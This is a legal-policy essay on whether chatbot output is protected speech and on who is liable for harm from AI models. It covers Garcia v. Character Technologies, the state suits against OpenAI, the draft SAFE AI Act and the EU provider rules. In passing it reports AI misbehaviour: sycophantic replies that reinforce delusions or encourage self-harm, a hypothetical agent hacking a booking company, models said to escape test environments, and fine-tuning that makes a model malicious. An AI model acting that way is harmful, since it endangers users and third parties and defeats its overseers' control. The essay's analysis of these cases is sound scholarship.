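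Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy proposed a stricter test, which they call "speech certainty," in a 2025 article in the *Stanford Law Review*. Under this test, something is a person's speech only if that person knows what they are saying when they say it. A programmer who types a greeting for an app to display meets the test because they know what every user will read. The developers of a machine-learning system don't meet it, because they can't be certain what the system will produce, so its output isn't their speech.

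The test is clear, but a developer can be certain of a reply without having chosen it. Suppose a developer switches off the random element in a model's replies, asks it a question and reads the answer. The developer now knows what answer the next person to ask the same question in the same words will get, but didn't choose any of it. Another developer may write a new answer and edit the model so that it gives that answer 99 times out of 100. This developer chose the words but can't be certain that a given user will see them. It would be odd to count the first answer as its developer's own speech but not the second.

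Barthold has another counterexample, this one to any rule that requires a human choice behind each output. Jackson Pollock didn't know exactly where his paint would land, yet nobody doubts that the First Amendment protects his paintings. The example is less damaging than it seems, because Pollock could check the finished canvas before he showed it to anyone, whereas nobody at Character Technologies read the reply to Sewell before he did.

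### The case for editorial choices

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson set out much of the opposing case in a 2023 essay, *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*. They argued for protecting AI output based on the rights of a model's creators and, more importantly, the rights of its users. Volokh (2024) develops both arguments in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*.

Volokh compares an AI company, as a creator, to a newspaper publisher. A publisher hires reporters, sets procedures and decides what kind of paper it will be, even though it doesn't write the articles. An AI company selects training data, fine-tunes the model, has people rate its answers and adds safeguards, according to its own preferences. Some companies try to keep their models from producing hate speech, while others advertise "uncensored" models. Volokh concedes that developers neither intend nor foresee some outputs,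 but argues that the output reflects their views at least in part, and that this should be enough.

Barthold puts the claim more strongly. In Moody, a majority of the Supreme Court said that choosing and arranging other people's posts is itself expression. The Court had said much the same in 1995 about a St Patrick's Day parade in Boston, whose organisers admitted almost anyone but excluded a gay group. Barthold argues that choosing data, training goals and rules for a chatbot is expression too. Conway looked for an expressive choice behind the output. Barthold replies that the parade organisers would have had the same protection if they had admitted everybody, so a company doesn't lose it by letting its chatbot talk about everything. In Barthold's view, as long as a person made some choice along the way, all that should matter is whether the end product is expressive.

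Barthold's best example is Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 produced pictures of black Nazis and Asian Vikings. The public blamed Google, and Google changed the system. Barthold asks why anyone would have cared if the pictures expressed nothing on Google's part.

The episode shows that Google could shape what Gemini produced and that people held the company responsible. It is weaker evidence that the pictures were Google's message. Google paused the feature because the pictures were inaccurate, which suggests that it wanted more variety in general and didn't mean to say anything about who served in the German army. People can also hold a company responsible for a product that expresses no opinion, such as a car with faulty brakes.

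The newspaper comparison has a similar gap. An editor can read an article before it appears, and the reporter who wrote it is a person with free speech rights. A chatbot's reply is not written by a person, and nobody reviews it before the user sees it. The people in the parade, too, each had something to say.

Still, the argument about editorial choice is strong against a law that, for example, ordered companies to train their models to praise the government, or to leave certain books out of the training data. Such a law would override decisions that people had made deliberately and for reasons they could state. Salib partly accepts this, granting that fine-tuning a model might be expressive even if nothing the model later writes is the fine-tuner's speech. The two sides therefore disagree more about suits like Garcia's, which concern particular replies, than about laws on how companies may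 train their models.

### Listeners' rights

If the First Amendment protects the reader, it may not matter how much the developer controlled the output. Volokh considers readers' rights the strongest ground for protection. Americans have a right to read foreign propaganda, advertisements and the works of Aristotle, although foreign governments and the dead cannot assert First Amendment rights. A law that stopped chatbots from criticising the government or discussing abortion would deprive users of arguments they might find persuasive, whether or not any developer agreed with them.

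Barthold supports this with a series of Supreme Court cases. In 1965 the Court struck down a law that made people return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In 1959 it had overturned the conviction of a Los Angeles bookseller for stocking an obscene book. The Court reasoned that a bookseller liable for every book in his shop would stock only those he had inspected, and the public would have less to read. Barthold argues that holding an AI company liable for its chatbot's replies would restrict the public in the same way, because the company would cut back what the chatbot may discuss.

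The bookseller comparison works well because it doesn't require anyone to have chosen or even known the words in question. But the Court objected to holding booksellers liable without knowledge of what a book contained, so the case is much less help to a company that knows what its chatbot tends to write or has received a complaint about it.

Scholars also disagree about whether listeners have rights when nobody is speaking. Barthold admits that the Supreme Court has sometimes described the right to hear as the counterpart of someone else's right to speak, and that the propaganda of 1965 came from human propagandists. Atkinson and colleagues conclude that without speech, listeners have no right, or at most a weak one. Salib's middle position seems more plausible. It would protect listeners, but with a more lenient test than the one that applies when the government silences a speaker. A ban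 on chatbots that discuss abortion would harm the people who wanted to read about it, which is hard to explain if listeners have no rights at all.

Users also have their own interest in speaking, since many use chatbots to draft things they then publish. Volokh compares chatbots to cameras, which courts protect because people use them to make speech. That argument gives Character Technologies little help, because Sewell wasn't drafting anything for publication. Goldman thinks Conway should have ruled for the company on speech, but is "extremely uncomfortable" with celebrating a listener's right when the listener was allegedly addicted to what he received and harmed himself.

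### Would better editing make more of the output the developer's speech?

Salib makes the technical claim that developers can hardly make a model say what the developers themselves think. This holds up well for a model's output as a whole but is too strong for single answers, since MEND could already set chosen answers in 2021 and one sentence in a system prompt can do the same. With Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic made a model bring up one subject in most conversations, though it didn't choose what the model wrote about that subject.

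However, being able to set an answer doesn't make it the developer's speech. If a developer hasn't edited the model's answer about rootworms, that answer is no more the developer's message than it was before editing existed. When a developer does write "Andy Burnham" and the model gives that answer, there is a good case for attributing it to the developer, because a person chose those words for that question. That reasoning doesn't extend to an edit's side effects. After MEND's edit about the president of Mexico, the model also named him as vice president, which nobody had intended.

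The answer to whether better editing would enlarge protection therefore depends on the theory:

| Theory | What has to be shown | Effect of better editing |
|---|---|---|
| Salib | The creator chose a message and made the outputs carry it | Small, because most answers would still be ones nobody chose |
| Atkinson and colleagues | The developer directed a particular output | More protection, one directed answer at a time |
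| Austin and Levy | The speaker knew what was being said | More protection where an edit works so reliably that the developer knows the answer |
| Editorial choice (Volokh, Barthold) | People made choices about data, training and rules | Almost none, because today's choices already suffice |
| Listeners' rights (Volokh, Barthold) | Users would lose access to information or ideas | None |

Even on the theories where editing helps make a model's output the developer's speech, it would apply to little of that output. The longest run among the 2026 methods was 50,000 edits. A developer that wrote 50,000 answers by hand would have something like a small encyclopedia and could reasonably claim those entries as its own, but users could still ask the model about everything the entries don't cover.

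Salib imagines an AI system that is an exact digital copy of a person's brain. It would give the answers that person would give, but Salib thinks it plausible, though not certain, that the person still wouldn't have said them. If that is right, no improvement in training could by itself turn a model's output into its developer's speech, because matching someone's opinions perfectly isn't an act of communication. An answer or instruction that somebody wrote is different, because that person decided to say that particular thing.

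Better editing could matter more by making it easier to write laws that survive First Amendment challenges. Salib points out that developers control outputs so imprecisely that a law against instructions for the nerve agent VX would also have to cover milder substances such as tear gas, to leave a margin for error. Courts look for such a margin when they decide whether a law is narrowly tailored. If developers could reliably remove the VX instructions without affecting the rest of chemistry, a legislature could forbid only those instructions. More precise control might then lead to more regulation of dangerous outputs, even if courts decided that all output was protected speech.

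### What a company gives up by claiming the words

A company that claims a chatbot's output as its own expression becomes the obvious defendant when the output is false. Goldman thinks this is why Character Technologies relied on its users' rights. The company argued that users may receive the words, whoever produced them. This let it avoid saying that it published them, so it could still deny being the publisher in a defamation case. Goldman compares this to speaking in the passive voice, and he thinks the company confused the judge and gave up some of its best arguments by doing it.

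The conflict is sharpest over Section 230, which covers only information that someone else provides. A company can hardly tell one court that its chatbot's replies reflect its editorial judgment and tell another that they are someone else's information. But staying silent about authorship may help the company less than it hopes, because Section 230 treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider. Volokh argues that an AI company meets that description because its own program composes the text, whether or not the company calls the text its expression.

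Being a speaker also helps a company in a defamation case. The First Amendment is why a public figure has to prove actual malice. If a chatbot's output weren't protected speech, a state might be free to make the company pay for a false statement without proof of fault. So a company that gives up the claim to protection could also lose its best defence.

Whether a company benefits from claiming a chatbot's output as its own speech depends on the harm. In a case like Garcia's, no established exception to the First Amendment clearly covers what the chatbot wrote, so protection could defeat most of the claims that rest on its words. In a defamation case, protection only makes the plaintiff's claim harder to prove. A company that expects mostly suits like Garcia's therefore has good reason to claim the output as speech. A company that runs a search engine and receives complaints that its output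 accuses people of invented crimes has more to lose by doing so.

Deliberate control makes the conflict worse, because the instruction, edit or reward that best supports a company's claim to be speaking would also be the plaintiff's best evidence. Robby Starbuck alleges that Google engineered its AI to be biased against him, and Claims Journal reports that he got this from the chatbot itself. The chatbot's account is very weak evidence, as are Grok's explanations of its own behaviour, but in July 2026, before the parties had exchanged any evidence, Judge Adams declined to disregard the theory. If Google did this, the accusations against Starbuck would be its own message in the fullest sense, and the deliberate bias would be strong evidence that Google knew they were false or didn't care.

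Courts were still dealing with these questions in 2026. In February, the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported that a San Francisco judge had ordered 13 suits to be coordinated. The suits blame ChatGPT for serious harm to users' mental health, including suicides. In April, a federal judge decided that a separate suit over two deaths did not have to wait for the state cases. That decision was not about speech, as described in the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

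The free speech defence has also come up in a suit over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman whose husband died there says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss her case, arguing that it couldn't have known what he intended and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company from her claims (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI can consistently claim both free speech protection and ignorance of the gunman's plans, since a publisher can claim a right to print a book without knowing what one reader will do with it. But if the court accepts that ChatGPT's replies are speech, it will still have to decide whether they are OpenAI's speech or only something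 the gunman had a right to read.

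## Liability for harm that no developer intended

A chatbot's reply can hurt someone even if it is nobody's speech, and the developer may be able to show that it trained the model not to give such replies. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that in cases like this it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts, be free to decide, and have an alternative. An ordinary machine's manual specifies what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it has control and is responsible for the results. If the machine does something the manual doesn't allow for, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible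 if the candle explodes.

Machines that learn don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines an elevator system that adjusts its own settings based on the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The operator gave no wrong command. The manufacturer supplied a sound learning algorithm but couldn't have predicted or prevented this behaviour. Neither is responsible, because they had no control over what happened. Matthias calls this the responsibility gap and expects it to widen as the programmer changes from a "coder" into a "creator of software organisms".

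Part of the argument is that nobody can read or correct what a neural network has learned. Research on neurons and model editing has made this less true than it was in 2004, but developers still lack the control that a coder had over a program.

The main reply is that a developer who doesn't control each output still controls the decisions that lead to it, such as how to train the model, how thoroughly to test it, whether to release it, and what to do about complaints. Matthias touches on this reply in two footnotes. In one, he accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* the elevators if the manual didn't warn of the dangers, but he calls this "a different point". In the other, he accepts that the manufacturer can predict the elevators' behaviour statistically, but he thinks this doesn't help, because knowing that 97 percent of elevators run within 1 percent of their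 best performance doesn't guarantee that a particular one will.

If a company knows that one conversation in 10,000 goes wrong and expects a million conversations, it has chosen to accept the risk of about 100 bad ones. This is true even though it didn't choose the words in any of them and can't tell which conversations they will be.

The habit OpenAI's model had of using the word "goblin" is a good test of both positions because nobody chose it. On Matthias's view, OpenAI wasn't responsible for the first goblins, since it didn't know that its reward favoured the word. The opposing view holds OpenAI responsible because it designed the reward and released the model. But those facts make it responsible only for the general risk that training has odd side effects, which it could have avoided entirely only by not training models. The case for holding OpenAI responsible is much stronger for the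 period after it noticed the habit. There is therefore a responsibility gap when a behaviour first appears without warning, but it closes as the developer learns more.

Chatbots also leave less of a responsibility gap than Matthias's elevator. The elevator keeps learning while people use it, so its manufacturer can never test the version that fails. A chatbot's weights normally stay fixed between updates, so its developer can test the exact model it is about to release, though not every conversation. Matthias adds that society can't do without learning machines, such as those used in medical diagnosis and traffic control, but that is harder to say of a chatbot that plays a fictional character for teenagers.

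Matthias also treats moral and legal responsibility together, although a court can order a company to pay for harm without blaming anyone. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, treat moral responsibility and liability as two problems arising from the same limits on prediction. Matthias (2009), in *From coder to creator*, proposed five criteria for a "purely legal responsibility". According to The Irish Times (2023), Matthias by then thought that closing the gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple, a view close to the main reply.

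### Three legal rules and one chatbot

American law has three main ways to decide whether a company must pay for harm it didn't intend, and they treat control differently. An example with invented numbers shows the differences.

Suppose a company trains its chatbot not to encourage self-harm. Training reduces how often it does so from one in 100 conversations with distressed users to one in 10,000. The chatbot has a million such conversations a year, so it still encourages self-harm in about 100 of them, and on average one of these leads to a death or serious injury. A second program that monitors conversations would stop 80 of the 100 and cost $2 million a year. The company doesn't install it, and the family of an injured user sues.

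Under any of the three rules, the family must show that the chatbot's reply helped to cause the injury. This can be difficult because courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act, though they make exceptions.

**Negligence** depends on what the company could have foreseen and whether it took reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula. A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution for which

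$$B < P \times L,$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm that it would prevent, and $L$ the size of that harm. If an injury counts as a loss of $10 million, the monitoring program prevents 0.8 injuries a year, worth $8 million, for $2 million. A court should add the cost to users whom the program interrupts for no good reason, but even if that doubled the burden, leaving the program out would still be careless.

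The company can't avoid liability by saying that it didn't foresee this reply, because negligence usually requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable. If it had simulated 50,000 conversations before release, it would have seen about five failures. The statistical knowledge that Matthias dismissed is therefore central to the family's case. The company's training of the model is good evidence of care, but it doesn't excuse the company from taking a further precaution that was cheap and effective.

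**Design defect** concerns the product more than the company's conduct. In many states the family must show that a safer, practical design was available. The company might answer that nobody knows how to remove the behaviour from the weights, and research on model editing would partly support that answer. But the product includes everything around the weights, so the family can point to the monitoring program. In some states the test is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, which doesn't require an alternative design. The family would also have to persuade the court that its complaint concerns the design of a product, the condition Judge Conway set in Garcia.

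Negligence and design defect lead to the same result in this example, but they needn't. If the company had reasonably relied on an outside tester who missed the failures, it might not have been careless, although its design would still have been worse than one it could have used.

Under full **strict liability**, a claimant does not have to show that the defendant could have foreseen the harm or used a safer design. American courts apply this rule to a few activities, such as blasting and keeping wild animals. Lawyers also call product liability "strict", but a claim about a design usually depends on whether a safer alternative was available. If full strict liability applied to chatbots, the company would have to pay even if it had installed the program and the injury came from one of the 20 conversations that the program missed.

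| Rule | What the family must show about control | Without the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company could have foreseen this kind of harm and failed to take reasonable care | Probably liable | Probably not liable |
| Design defect | A safer, practical design was available | Probably liable | Not liable unless an even safer design was available |
| Strict liability | Nothing | Liable | Liable |

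Strict liability provides compensation for the injured person but leaves open who, if anyone, is to blame. Matthias thinks it unjust to hold people responsible for the actions of machines they couldn't sufficiently control. This is a good reason not to punish a programmer, but a weaker reason not to make the company pay, because the injured person, who had even less control, would otherwise bear the cost. Matthias also mentions taxes and insurance as ways for society to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, and a company can insure itself much more easily than its users can.

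### What eight states say OpenAI could have done

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They based their claims on consumer protection laws, which let them challenge what the company told the public as well as what ChatGPT wrote.

According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it. They say it then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and helping users plan violent attacks. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) adds that the states accuse OpenAI of simulating human compassion to keep people talking and of not adequately disclosing risks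 it knew about.

OpenAI's control varied across the matters these allegations concern. It had full control over what it said about ChatGPT's safety and which risks it disclosed. It could shape how agreeable the model was, but not precisely, as the GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed. It had least control over individual replies. The limits of training are therefore OpenAI's weakest defence against the deception claim. If it called the product safe while knowing of serious dangers, it doesn't matter for that claim whether anyone could have prevented a particular reply.

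OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect". It pointed to parental controls and break reminders. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stronger safeguards. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the whole industry rather than one company.

At least in a negligence case, OpenAI can fairly answer a complaint about one bad reply by saying that no system is perfect. That defence is weaker against the charge that OpenAI deliberately made ChatGPT agreeable, and it doesn't address the charge that the company misled people. The new protections could also lead people to ask why OpenAI didn't introduce them earlier. American rules of evidence generally stop a plaintiff from using a later improvement to prove an earlier fault, because companies might otherwise avoid making improvements.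 But a plaintiff may use the improvement to show that a safer design was feasible, if the company denies this.

The states want civil penalties, damages, and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to stop OpenAI from developing models that improve themselves unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. An order to make ChatGPT less agreeable would be difficult to enforce, since a court would have to decide how agreeable ChatGPT may be and how to measure that. A court could much more easily verify that OpenAI had added an age check or a warning.

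States have used lawsuits to change technology companies before. The eight states' suits against OpenAI followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Florida had sued OpenAI in June, and British Columbia in September.

### The SAFE AI Act

Until recently, lawmakers were moving away from liability. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB-1047, an AI safety bill in which developer liability was among the most controversial provisions. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described three state bills that moved away from such provisions and focused on transparency. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the Trump administration had embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*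 (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it ambitious and say that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous.

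The word "unintended" is directly relevant to Matthias's argument, because a rule of this kind makes a developer answer for behaviour that nobody chose. The developer could no longer argue in its defence that no human decided on the model's action.

The rule's scope depends on what "actions" and "third parties" mean. In ordinary legal use, a third party is someone other than the two sides of a transaction, here the developer and the user. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to find a cheap hotel, and the agent breaks into a booking company's computers to get a better price. The booking company is a third party, and the break-in is clearly an action. Jacobs seems to have such cases in mind. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), she complains that companies write their own rules while their models "break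 out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

The distressed user in the earlier example was talking to the chatbot and so was not a third party. The family would therefore probably have to rely on negligence or design defect. Wolf River Electric, the solar company that lost customers over a false AI summary, is a third party, but a court might not regard a false statement as an action.

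There are good reasons to protect third parties more strongly than users. A user can read a warning, choose a more cautious product or stop using it. The booking company never agreed to anything and may not know that the agent exists until after the break-in. The case for treating them differently is weaker when the user is a child or is ill, because their choice to take the risk means less.

The draft has one Republican sponsor, Maloy, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast.

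### When does someone who changes a model become its provider?

So far we have treated the developer as a single company, but many businesses fine-tune a model that someone else trained. If the fine-tuned model then causes harm, each company can blame the other.

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, which has to document the model, summarise its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies such a model becomes a provider itself. In principle this happens if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission uses the amount of computing:

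$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}},$$

where each $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed one. For a model with systemic risk, it is a third of $10^{25}$ operations, and for other general-purpose models, a third of $10^{23}$. A modifier that passes the threshold has to document only its own changes, unless the model has systemic risk, in which case it takes on the wider duties too.

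Very little fine-tuning comes near this threshold. A common estimate is that training a model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations. When someone fine-tunes all the weights of the same model, $N$ cancels out:

$$\frac{C_{\text{modification}}}{C_{\text{original}}} \approx \frac{D_{\text{modification}}}{D_{\text{original}}}.$$

For a model originally trained on 15 trillion tokens, a company would have to train on another 5 trillion to reach the threshold. The insecure-code experiment used 6,000 examples. If each had 500 tokens, one pass through them would be 3 million tokens, less than a millionth of the threshold. Yet such training can make a model give malicious answers about subjects unrelated to code. A ROME edit needs even less computing than this fine-tuning, and a new system prompt requires no training.

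A threshold based on computing effort therefore can't catch an edit that takes little computing but has large effects. However, a company can calculate how much computing it will use before it starts, and a small business that teaches a model its product names can be sure that it won't take on a provider's duties. The Commission also presented the threshold as an indication of a significant change, so it might still treat a modification that falls below it as significant. But a company that reads the guidelines will reasonably assume that it is safe below the threshold.

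A better criterion would be how much the model's behaviour changes. A modifier could run a fixed set of safety tests before and after its changes, and take on a provider's duties if the results became much worse. This takes more work than a calculation, and a short test can miss a change that shows in only a few answers, such as the one caused by training on insecure code. The two approaches could be combined, so that large modifications would bring these duties automatically and small ones would do so only if the test results became much worse.

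The provider rule also doesn't determine who pays an injured person. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left, including how to divide responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system.

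Some of these cases will fall under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, but not that the company was careless. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it to others, counts as a manufacturer. Where product safety rules don't define a substantial modification, the test is whether the change created a new hazard or increased the risk. Training a model on 6,000 harmful examples could therefore be more likely to count as a substantial modification than training it on 5 trillion harmless tokens.

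### Blunt restrictions or finer control

A common objection to stricter liability is that no company can review millions of private conversations, so it will protect itself by making the chatbot avoid whole subjects. This could happen in the example of the distressed users. Suppose the company earns $3 million a year from those conversations. Under negligence, it installs the monitoring program for $2 million, isn't liable for the 20 bad conversations that remain, and makes $1 million. Under strict liability, it also has to pay for the injuries from those 20, which average $2 million a year. It would then lose $1 million, so it does better if the chatbot refuses to talk to distressed people at all.

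That might be bad for users as a whole. Many of the other 999,900 conversations may have comforted someone or persuaded them to see a doctor, but the company earns only what users pay, not what the conversations are worth to them. If it had to pay for all the harm and received only a small part of the benefit, it would make the model refuse too often.

But strict liability also gives the company a reason to look for finer control. Suppose researchers could develop a way to prevent 15 of the 20 remaining bad conversations for $300,000 a year. This would save $1.5 million in compensation, and the company could keep the subject open at a profit of $200,000. Under negligence, the company pays nothing for those 20 conversations, so it has little financial reason to fund the research. If someone else developed the method, the company would have to use it under Hand's formula, so it might even prefer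 that nobody develop it.

The reply works only if better methods are available soon enough and cost less than a refusal. Refusals are cheap and quick to add, as OpenAI showed when ChatGPT stopped writing certain people's names, but reliable edits to the weights don't exist yet. In the short run, strict liability would probably lead developers to block more, and better methods would come later, if at all. The incentive is also weaker in practice than in the example, because many injured people never sue, and families may never see the conversation.

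For these reasons, strict liability suits an agent that breaks into someone's computers better than a chatbot that talks to people in distress. If liability for break-ins leads a developer to restrict what its agents can do without permission, its customers lose some convenience and third parties are safer. If a chatbot's developer responds to liability by blocking conversations about self-harm, much of the loss falls on the people the rule was supposed to protect. Under negligence or design defect, a court can count that loss when it decides whether the company should have blocked the subject. Under strict liability, the court doesn't decide what the company should have done, so it would have no reason to consider the loss.
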